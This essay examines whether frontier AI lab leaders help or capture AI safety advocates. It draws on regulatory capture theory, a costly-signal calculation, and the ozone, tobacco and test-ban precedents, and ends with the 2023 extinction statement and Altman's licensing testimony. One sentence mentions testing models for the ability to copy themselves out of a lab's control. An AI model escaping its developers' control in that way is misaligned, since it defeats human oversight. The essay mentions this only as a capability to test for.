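# AI Lab Leaders as Allies of Safety Advocates, and the Risk of Capture

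## What an ally inside the industry can offer, and what capture means

Safety advocates campaign for measures to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence will cause mass casualties, escape human control, or drive humanity extinct. Several of the best-known people who voice the same fears run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. In May 2023, all three signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

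They also went on building the technology. They usually say that somebody will build it regardless, and that careful developers at the front can influence both the technology and the rules. Critics reply that such warnings also advertise the product's power and give the leaders who make them a say in government rules. Both can be true of the same person. For an advocate deciding whether to work with a lab leader, motive matters mainly because it helps predict what the company will do when there is a vote on a binding rule, meaning a legal duty that the state or a court can enforce.

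Sociologists have long studied what movements get from powerful allies, and economists and political scientists have long studied how industries shape rules to their own advantage.

### What a movement gains

An elite ally is a powerful insider who supports some of a movement's aims. *Power in Movement* (3rd ed., 2011), by the political scientist Sidney Tarrow, lists influential allies as one of four conditions that encourage people to act together, along with wider access to politics, unstable party alignments and splits within the elite. An ally can speak for a movement where its members have no standing, shield it from repression, or negotiate for it.

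An ally inside the industry most obviously offers credibility. Tarrow notes that the peace and antinuclear movements relied heavily on the prestige of physicists. A lab leader who warns about their own product gains further credibility by appearing to speak against their own interest. Lab leaders also offer access, because officials who would not return a campaigner's call will meet a chief executive. Lab staff have information that outsiders lack, such as what unreleased models can do and which safeguards are practical.

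An ally inside the industry can also split the opposition to a bill. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and one expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence" on governments. If that is right, a single large company that breaks ranks seriously weakens the opposition, because opponents can no longer tell legislators that the whole industry thinks a bill is unworkable.

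The classic source of evidence that allies help is the sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American protest and reform groups active between 1800 and 1945. Gamson found that groups with political allies succeeded more often. Tarrow adds that the United Farm Workers of the 1960s, who had outside supporters, did better than farm labour organisers in the 1940s, who did not.

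Gamson published the full dataset, and other researchers reanalysed it with different methods. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews their conflicting findings. Steedly and Foley ranked the number of alliances second among the predictors of success, behind having goals that did not involve displacing the opponent. Mirowsky and Ross found that a group's own beliefs, goals and organisation mattered more than help from third parties. Goldstone concluded that organisation and tactics made no difference and that national crises decided when groups won. The 53 cases, many of them trade unions, could not settle the question. Success could also attract allies, since powerful people like to join a campaign that is already winning. Allies probably help, by an unknown amount, and probably help most when the movement does not ask them to go out of business, which is a problem for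 anyone who wants frontier development to stop.

### What a movement can lose

Gamson measured success in two ways: whether opponents accepted the group as a legitimate voice, and whether the people it spoke for gained anything new. Together, these measures give four possible outcomes. A group that achieves both has won a full response, and one that achieves neither has collapsed. Gains without acceptance are preemption, in which the authorities grant the demand but ignore the group. (This differs from legal preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state law.) Acceptance without gains is co-optation, as when a safety group has a place on every advisory panel but has won no legislation. Giugni points out that Gamson made little use of this scheme in the statistics, but it describes the advocate's worry well.

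Diluted demands are one route to capture. Tarrow observes that a movement with an extreme demand can lose out to a group that puts the same claim in a more acceptable form. In his account, elites take up reform when outside pressure gives them a reason to advance their own policies and careers, and the result may owe little to the protesters. He gives the example of France, where protesters had minimal impact on the educational reform that followed the revolt of May 1968. Similarly, a lab leader who endorses "regulation" may end up deciding what the word covers.

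Another route is demobilisation. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, traces the idea to studies by Peter Eisinger and Charles Tilly, who argued that protest peaks at middling levels of political openness, because people are afraid to protest in a closed system and have easier ways to be heard in a very open one. So a movement that gains access through protest may then stop protesting. Meyer cites Tarrow's work on Italy between 1965 and 1975, where some activists moved into conventional politics, reduced their claims and moderated their tactics. This may be a sensible trade if conventional politics gets results. Meyer also reports that the relatively few studies that tested this family of theories against rivals produced mixed results.

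Dependence is harder to see from outside. Tarrow calls external support a mixed blessing because it keeps some groups alive but tempts others to neglect their own members. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis goes further and describes "movement capture", in which private funders use money to redirect a movement's agenda. Her example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). In 1916 it began a large campaign against lynching and mob violence, with mass demonstrations, a bill in Congress and later a landmark Supreme Court ruling. By 1925 it was badly short of money. The Garland Fund, a foundation, then offered the largest donation the NAACP had ever received, and tied it to work on education. Francis read both organisations' archives and coded the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 by topic. She concludes that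 the fund was a principal cause of the NAACP's shift away from fighting racial violence.

The redirected campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, so a movement can be captured in this sense and still win a historic victory. Whether this was capture is also disputed. Legal History Blog's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020) introduces an exchange between Francis and the legal historian John Fabian Witt titled "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?" That question is hard to answer even a century later with both organizations' files, and it may have no clear answer when a funder and a grantee already share most of their views.

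### What counts as capture

Francis borrowed the word from economics. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and has it designed for its own benefit. The state can help companies in ways the market cannot, such as by keeping out new competitors or keeping prices high. A few firms gain a great deal from such regulations, while each consumer loses too little to fight them. In Stigler's account, a captured regulator therefore regulates too much and in the wrong places.

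Later scholars noticed that industries more often want less regulation. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter used the term "corrosive capture" for influence that weakens rules or their enforcement. Regulatory capture now means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, whether through more regulation or less.

A definition that wide is easy to misuse. Carpenter and the historian David Moss, as editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a stricter standard of evidence. Anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and finally show that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. A meeting, a donation or a friendly quotation is a reason to investigate further, but doesn't prove capture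 on its own. Wei and colleagues use a similar two-part test, in which the policy outcome must be against the public interest and result from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good law doesn't count as capture.

The first step is difficult because people have different goals for AI regulation. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what it should achieve, they collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Honest observers can disagree about whether passing an amendment was capture because they disagree about what the law was for.

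Capture can also happen without a bribe, a threat or even a conscious favour. James Kwak, a law professor who wrote on the 2008 financial crisis, described cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's view because they listen more readily to people who seem like them, have high status or meet them socially. This is a risk for anyone recruiting elite allies, because the status that makes a lab leader persuasive on safety can also draw both officials and advocates toward the industry's view.

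The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known description of this kind of alliance in a 1983 article about American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers profited from the laws because they had no legal competition on Sundays. In the comparison with AI, safety advocates are the Baptists and the labs are the bootleggers. The comparison is a useful warning, but it does not show that the Sunday laws were bad, since they closed the shops as the Baptists wanted. Whether people drank less is a separate question, and the equivalent question for a safety law is whether it reduces the danger.

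### Two attempts to observe it

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans in government, universities and civil society, plus three from EU organisations and one from the UK. None of the people they contacted worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

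| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Talk of an arms race with China; company safety policies held up as the model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company funding of university labs; researchers' need for company computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Silence about training data and models; hand-picked success stories |
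| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to admired technology executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider at all, came up in the most interviews, two more than advocacy. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of what are now called safety frameworks, which are companies' written policies on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. Some experts feared that such documents would set the terms of later law. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can do good.

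Most of the experts did not think that US policy was captured at the time. Most also worried that rules would be too weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. These findings give little support to the popular version of the charge, in which frightened-sounding executives want strict rules to shut out start-ups. The study also reports that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

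The counts record how many interviews raised a channel, not how much the channel changed policy. Showing interviewees a list in advance will also have prompted some of the answers. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues looked only for harmful influence. AI policy has also changed a lot since early 2024, when no government in the US, the UK or the EU was yet enforcing a rule on general-purpose AI.

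In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, including lobbying, the revolving door (officials taking industry jobs, or the reverse), "ethics washing" and disregard of existing law. Pairs of researchers then read 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they saw, 249 instances in all. The most common categories were influence over public discourse and evasion of law, and the most frequent justification for capture was the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

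Twenty-five of the 100 articles came from a collection the researchers had assembled of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. A pooled figure across all 100 therefore depends as much on how the team chose its articles as on the industry's conduct. The Reuters figures probably understate capture, since a wire report on a summit will rarely mention informal contact such as private dinners.

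The labelling was also difficult. Working separately, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and agreed on a final set. Birhane and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome, so none of the 249 instances meets the standard of Carpenter and Moss. Several would not count even as attempts, since a company that breaches copyright may be breaking the law without trying to shape it. Birhane and colleagues' call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency goes well beyond what a count of news reports can support. The list of mechanisms is still a useful guide to where to look. Its definition of ethics washing, posing as a guardian of safety "without meaningful actions", rightly emphasises what a company does.

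### How much an endorsement should count

A company's action is meaningful evidence of sincerity when an insincere company would be unlikely to take it because it would have to give up too much. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

Suppose that a lab is either sincere, meaning that it would support an effective safety law even at a loss to itself, or strategic, meaning that it supports only what suits it. An advocate begins undecided, at 50%. The lab then announces that it favours AI regulation. Saying so is free, so 90% of sincere labs would do it and so would 80% of strategic ones. By Bayes' rule the chance that the lab is sincere becomes

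(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%.

The announcement has moved the advocate by three points. Now suppose that the lab does something expensive instead, such as backing a specific bill that would delay its own products. Sixty per cent of sincere labs would do this and 10% of strategic ones:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the rate for sincere labs and the rate for strategic ones. That ratio is 9 to 8 for the endorsement, which requires no sacrifice, and 6 to 1 for the act that does. A sceptic who starts out thinking a company has a 20% chance of being sincere should move only to 22% after the endorsement, but to 60% after the sacrifice. People with very different opinions of a company can therefore agree on which evidence should shift them. Although an endorsement is weak evidence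 of sincerity, a refusal to endorse is fairly strong evidence against it. Strategic labs are twice as likely as sincere ones to refuse, so a refusal lowers the probability that a lab is sincere from 50% to 33%.

All this holds only if the bill actually puts the lab at a disadvantage. If it would hurt the lab's rivals more than the lab, strategic companies have a reason to support it. If 40% of them do so instead of 10%, the 86% figure drops to 60%.

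### When a rule suits the companies it binds

A binding rule can hurt smaller rivals more than a large company when compliance costs every company about the same. If a law requires safety tests, reports and a compliance team at a fixed cost of $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25% and may well go out of business. The large company might therefore welcome the law whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction. This is Stigler's argument in its simplest form, and it doesn't assume that anyone is acting in bad faith.

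An exemption for small firms greatly weakens the argument that compliance costs protect big labs from start-ups. If the law applies only above $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties in California's 2025 transparency law, the start-up pays nothing. A $5 million compliance bill would take 1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Any cost advantage would then go to start-ups. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted the argument even without an exemption, saying that regulatory barriers to entry were beside the point with "billion-dollar training runs". The computing bill keeps competitors out, since $5 million in compliance costs adds only 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion run.

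Some of the competitive motive remains even among large companies. Another expert suggested that a big firm may want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors have to catch up. If compliance costs $5 million and a lab already spends $4 million of that on its own safety framework, the law costs it only $1 million more, while an equally large rival without a framework must spend the full $5 million. The first lab therefore has a selfish reason to support the rule, but a safety advocate would also want the careless company to do what the careful one does. The advocate's main worry is a rule that requires only what the first lab already does, because the company would then get credit for supporting regulation without changing its own conduct.

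### Capture as a charge against regulation

An investor or company that opposes a rule can accuse the rule's supporters of seeking capture, and so present its own commercial interest as a defence of small firms and the public. People sometimes call this reverse regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that serve the accuser. Their examples include evidence given to a House of Lords inquiry by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They also cite a 2021 study of Boston's ride-for-hire trade, in which talk of capture helped to legitimise deregulation.

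Scholars also make this argument. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to capture instead, because officials who lack expertise will get it from dominant companies with a stake in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses capture as part of a case against a central AI regulator, and adds that the process "need not be a corrupt one". Both are right that AI has features that make capture likely. But a general risk of capture is not evidence that a particular bill is captured, and rejecting a bill does not remove industry influence, since part of the industry may have lobbied for having no rule. The claim that Anthropic supports a bill for selfish reasons needs the same three kinds of proof as the claim that Andreessen Horowitz opposes it for selfish reasons.

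### Three questions for the cases

Outsiders can rarely prove what an executive believes, but they can often find out what the company supported, what it gave up and what it asked for in private.

A company's endorsement is more valuable when it is specific. Support for "regulation" or "guardrails" commits the company to nothing. Support for a named bill is worth more, particularly if the bill allows pre-harm enforcement, which means penalising a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone has been hurt. A voluntary commitment falls somewhere in between, because it can be very precise but the company can drop it without legal penalty.

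*What did the company give up?* The net loss matters, after subtracting good publicity, any damage to competitors and whatever the company was already doing. Lost sales, a delayed model or a quarrel with a government would count for a lot, and a signature for almost nothing.

One test of an industry ally is whether their private lobbying matches their public position. This lobbying includes letters to legislators, proposed amendments, political donations and the work of trade associations. Wei and colleagues heard that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that larger members may have the most influence over them. A chief executive can therefore call for a law in public while paying dues to an association that is trying to block it.

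## Three precedents: ozone, tobacco and the nuclear test ban

The chemical company DuPont, the cigarette maker Philip Morris and President John F. Kennedy each eventually backed a binding rule on something they made or controlled. None is a close match for AI, but historians have had decades to study what followed, and in the tobacco case they also have the company's internal files.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

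Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of cheap, stable and non-toxic chemicals, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked Congress to wait for the research.

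*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how big consumer brands began dropping CFCs from their sprays in 1975, before the US government banned most aerosol uses. European governments refused to copy the ban, and US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped found a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose them. The threat of regulation soon faded, and DuPont stopped its research on substitutes.

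In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer two DuPont scientists reran the calculations assuming rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont publicly supported an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current levels. It estimated that substitutes could be sold in volume in about five years if the market or regulators provided the incentive.

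Historians disagree about how boldly DuPont acted. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits the company with single-handedly breaking a united industry front. Maxwell and Briscoe say it tried to persuade the Alliance from inside and waited for the Alliance's announcement before publishing its position. If they are right, DuPont helped most by winning over its trade association.

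The treaty went well beyond what DuPont had endorsed. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, told Grist (2011) that US producers had accepted something like a freeze and "screamed bloody murder" when American negotiators pressed for elimination. The UN Environment Programme's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) froze each industrialised country's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. DuPont supported the treaty anyway. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it did so because it expected a stricter American law if the treaty failed, and had assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from the treaty.

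DuPont made its larger concession in March 1988. At the start of the month, its chairman turned down a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. On 15 March a scientific panel reported that ozone had already thinned by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out production entirely. An executive later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers had settled the commercial question in 1986, when they turned towards substitutes. They also report that the vice-president for external affairs wanted DuPont to announce first and get most of the public credit. Falkner points out that companies that used CFCs read the same findings and went on defending the existing limits. The science therefore explains the timing of DuPont's decision well, but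 not why DuPont found the decision so much easier than its customers did.

Part of the answer is that the two most common CFCs had become a poor business. The industry had too many factories, and prices had not risen in real terms for a decade. DuPont expected that substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and that only a few large companies would be able to make them.

This gave rise to a popular story that DuPont already had its replacement chemicals and wanted a treaty to force people to buy them. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), gives a milder version, in which American manufacturers had already begun to move to safe alternatives. Parson calls the belief that alternatives were ready "simply erroneous". Chemists had known the candidate molecules for years, but DuPont told the EPA the same thing in 1986 as in 1979, because it had done no research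 in between. Parson traces the rumour of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival.

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) tested the two accounts by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 CFC substitutes. The count was low and flat until 1987, then rose by about 400% compared with a control group of industrial chemicals that had similar uses and no link to ozone. A different statistical method put the rise at about 135%. If companies had already finished their inventions, they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty was signed, but the count rose gradually, without a spike. However, patent counts don't show what managers expected. DuPont could have had no substitute ready and still have backed the treaty because it thought it would develop one before its competitors.

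The treaty did bind the producers, and their goodwill had little to do with it. Officials could count CFCs in tonnes. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so a company could not escape the limits by moving abroad. Governments could also tighten those limits, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. Some later rules directly hurt DuPont's interests. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. Electronics companies, whose business had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC sales, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their process so that no cleaning was needed.

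Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. The World Meteorological Organization (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, although weather also affects the size of the hole each year.

Some treaty would probably have passed without DuPont. The ozone hole had alarmed the public, the EPA was threatening to act alone, and the US delegation wanted more than any producer did. DuPont's change of position in 1986 made the talks easier. Its 1988 promise of a phase-out seems to have mattered more, because other companies could no longer plausibly call a phase-out impossible once the biggest producer had promised one. Hoechst, the largest German producer, followed in December, and Germany then pushed the rest of the European Community towards an earlier date. Falkner treats these corporate decisions as the driving force, while Parson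 and Dugoua stress that the companies did the research because a rule was coming. Both views can be right if a modest binding rule prompted the research, which then made producers willing to accept a stricter rule.

The comparison with AI breaks down because the labs have more to lose financially. CFCs brought in 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover, and DuPont could sell its customers another chemical. A frontier lab that stopped building more capable models would be giving up its main business, with no safer product to sell at ten times the price. Ozone campaigners could also point to a measured loss of ozone, whereas nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe in the same way.

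### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes. The tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never given the agency that power. By then Philip Morris was changing its strategy. Anne Landman, writing for the advocacy site PR Watch, describes a 1998 memo in which Mark Berlind, a Philip Morris lawyer, recommended that the company campaign for regulation. Berlind wanted to preserve the principle that adults may choose to take the risks of smoking.

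Other internal documents, which the companies had to publish after lawsuits, link the new policy to the firm's terrible reputation, which managers thought was hurting its share price, staff morale and political influence. Ruth Malone, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, studied these files (UCSF, 2005). In the company's market research, 63% of the public felt that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. Malone urged caution about any bill that the world's largest tobacco company found acceptable.

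In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA power to review new products before sale, demand lists of ingredients and lower nicotine levels. The Act banned sweet and fruit flavours in cigarettes and words such as "light" and "mild", and ordered large pictorial warnings on packs. It also barred companies from telling customers that FDA regulation made a product less harmful, which denied them some of the benefit that Malone had feared. But the Act does not let the FDA ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero, and Congress left the agency to decide later what to do about menthol, by far the most popular flavour.

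Rivals such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, most of them Marlboros, and limits on advertising make it hard for a challenger to win smokers from a famous brand. Cigarettes on the market in February 2007 could also stay there, while anything newer needed the FDA's permission. The rivals had their own sales to protect, but their reasoning was sound. The law could still be good for health, since a company can keep its share of a shrinking market.

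Public-health groups had been arguing about such deals for more than a decade. In 1997 Matthew Myers, of what became the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined talks in which the companies offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept FDA authority in return for protection from many lawsuits. Other campaigners found the legal protection intolerable. A tougher bill without the protection the companies wanted died in the Senate in 1998, after the companies spent heavily to oppose it. Michael Pertschuk, a veteran tobacco-control advocate, argued in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) that the movement had wasted a historic chance.

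Myers's group later negotiated with Philip Morris over the FDA bill, and the main cancer, heart and lung charities supported the result. They reasoned that Congress would not act while the whole industry was opposed, and the House had already rejected a version that Philip Morris supported in 2004. Opponents such as Michael Siegel, a public-health researcher at Boston University, thought the bill would protect the company and give cigarettes an official seal of approval.

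PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* adds that a 1996 company planning exercise, Project Sunrise, included a proposal to weaken anti-smoking groups by dividing them. The groups did split over the bill, which suited the company. But campaigners sincerely disagreed about whether a flawed law was better than none, and they might have split without any such plan.

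The law's record is mixed. Flavoured cigarettes and "light" labels disappeared quickly, and companies now find it much harder to launch a new cigarette. The stronger measures have stalled. Courts blocked the first pictorial warnings in 2012, and a Texas judge postponed a second set in January 2025. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The agency did not propose a cap on nicotine until that month, more than 15 years after gaining the power to do so. Smoking fell from about 21% of American adults in 2009 to about 12% in 2022, but it had been falling since the 1960s. A sharp rise in the federal cigarette tax in April 2009 and the spread of e-cigarettes also make the law's effect hard to estimate.

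It is equally uncertain how much Philip Morris contributed. Its support helped keep the bill alive while Republicans controlled Congress. By 2009 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, and the Senate passed the bill 79 to 17. Given that margin, the health groups might have won without the company, and perhaps with menthol included.

Philip Morris sold a product that everyone knew to be deadly, in a declining market where it stood to gain a great deal from locking in the existing brands. An AI lab would gain little from locking in today's products, because rivals overtake each other within months. But AI companies' plans are harder to study. Scholars can read Philip Morris's planning memos only because lawsuits forced their release, and outsiders have no comparable archive for the AI companies.

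### Cousins, Kennedy and the test ban

Norman Cousins, editor of the popular American magazine *Saturday Review*, helped to found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957 to campaign against nuclear tests. The tests spread radioactive fallout, including strontium-90, which scientists found in milk and in children's teeth. In 1960, the year before Kennedy took office, Senator Thomas Dodd accused SANE of harbouring communists. To keep the group respectable, its leaders barred communists from membership, which led several prominent supporters to resign and many New York members to leave.

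Kennedy had long favoured a test ban, but in April 1962 he resumed tests in the atmosphere after the Soviet Union had done so. Talks then stalled over how many inspections each side could make on the other's territory to check for secret underground tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that the Americans had agreed to three a year and then raised the number. Kennedy asked Cousins, who had met Khrushchev once before on behalf of the Pope, to explain that this was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins met Khrushchev again in April 1963, reported that the Soviet leader was under pressure from hardliners, and urged Kennedy to make a dramatic offer of peace. Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June, written mainly by his aide Ted Sorensen, drew on Cousins's suggestions. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere,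 in space and under water.

Ratification needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Kennedy feared he did not have it. Cousins helped to organise a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which worked with the White House, bought advertisements and recruited business leaders, clergy and scientists. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

Fallout dropped sharply. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the largest programmes moved underground, where the treaty still allowed tests. Kennedy had won over his military chiefs by promising a vigorous underground programme, and successive presidents kept the promise. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, about two-thirds of them after the treaty. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into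 force.

Historians disagree about how much credit campaigners deserve for this. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), argues that a worldwide movement pushed reluctant governments into restraint. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) places the treaty within a wider settlement between the great powers, in which keeping West Germany free of nuclear weapons mattered more than fallout. Cousins described the private diplomacy in *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972), and had reason to remember it as decisive. But the Americans and British had offered almost the same partial ban in August 1962, and Moscow had refused it. Khrushchev's change of mind, which followed the Cuban missile crisis and a worsening quarrel with China, made the treaty possible. Cousins probably helped Khrushchev to trust Kennedy, but the case for his influence is stronger in the Senate campaign, where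 he was doing work that SANE had experience with.

The movement then shrank. In "From Activism to Apathy" (1984), Paul Boyer blames several things, including the Vietnam War, which absorbed the peace movement's energies, and an illusion that the danger had passed. Parents who had marched over contaminated milk no longer had that reason to protest, although the number of warheads kept growing. SANE survived, revived during the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s and merged with that campaign in 1987.

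Lab leaders have much less power over AI than Kennedy had over bombs. He could order a halt to American tests, and only a few states had a bomb to test. A chief executive can halt only one company's work, and competitors may carry on. Kennedy also had no shareholders and did not pay SANE's staff. The weapons laboratories are arguably a closer parallel to AI labs, and their scientists took both sides on the treaty. The physicist Hans Bethe supported it, while Edward Teller, who co-founded the Livermore weapons laboratory, testified against it.

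### Why the results differed

All three allies backed a rule they could accept. DuPont had other chemicals to sell, and the generals could still test underground. Philip Morris had no profitable replacement for cigarettes, but the law it supported kept them legal. Having an alternative doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Substitutes for CFCs removed most of the danger to the ozone layer, while underground testing removed the fallout but left the arms race unchanged. When a lab leader offers a compromise, an advocate would want to know whether the company's alternative would remove most of the danger or only part of it.

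The wording of the rules also mattered. The Montreal Protocol had numerical limits, deadlines, trade penalties and a way to tighten the limits. The test ban needed no inspectors, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from a distance. The tobacco law left its hardest questions to an agency, which then faced a lawsuit or a change of president each time it tried to answer them. An AI law that leaves a regulator to define adequate safeguards later would be closer to the tobacco law.

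The environmental groups also kept pressing the chemical industry after DuPont joined them. They lobbied for limits on DuPont's HCFCs, and Greenpeace campaigners climbed cranes at a Hoechst plant in 1989, after Hoechst had promised to stop making CFCs. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that needed neither CFCs nor the chemical industry's preferred substitutes. By 1996, Falkner reports, the technology had 90% of the German household market. The campaigners could do this because they did not depend on the chemical companies for money or expertise.

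## The 2023 extinction statement and the call for licensing

In the spring of 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, safety advocates asked the heads of the frontier labs to sign a statement on extinction risk. This was far less than campaigners had once asked of DuPont. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, had published an open letter asking labs to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but few of them worked at the leading labs.

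The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, then wrote a statement that proposed no specific action. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, thought a list of 30 interventions would dilute the message, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. He wanted people who disagreed about remedies to be able to sign together. The Center first showed the statement to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so he could speak freely. The statement then reached the labs, where employees began to sign it.

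The Center for AI Safety published the statement on 30 May with more than 350 signatures. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, did not sign, and according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader from Meta did. The other signatories it listed included professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

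DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the one-sentence statement did not specify what the risks were, how severe they were, what to do about them or who should do it. People who wanted a worldwide ban and people who wanted no new law could both sign it.

### Altman and Amodei before the Senate

Altman had already made a much more specific proposal on 16 May, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he tells Senator John Kennedy that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. Before release, models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves out of a lab's control, and independent auditors would check the results.

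Asked where the licensing threshold should fall, Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents. Less capable models from start-ups, researchers and open-source projects, which let anyone download and modify their software, would face lighter rules. The industry was already divided, as Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and did not think a new agency was necessary.

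Altman was less forthcoming about extinction. Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a fellow witness, cognitive scientist and industry critic, remarked that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The one-sentence statement he signed two weeks later went further than these answers by explicitly mentioning extinction.

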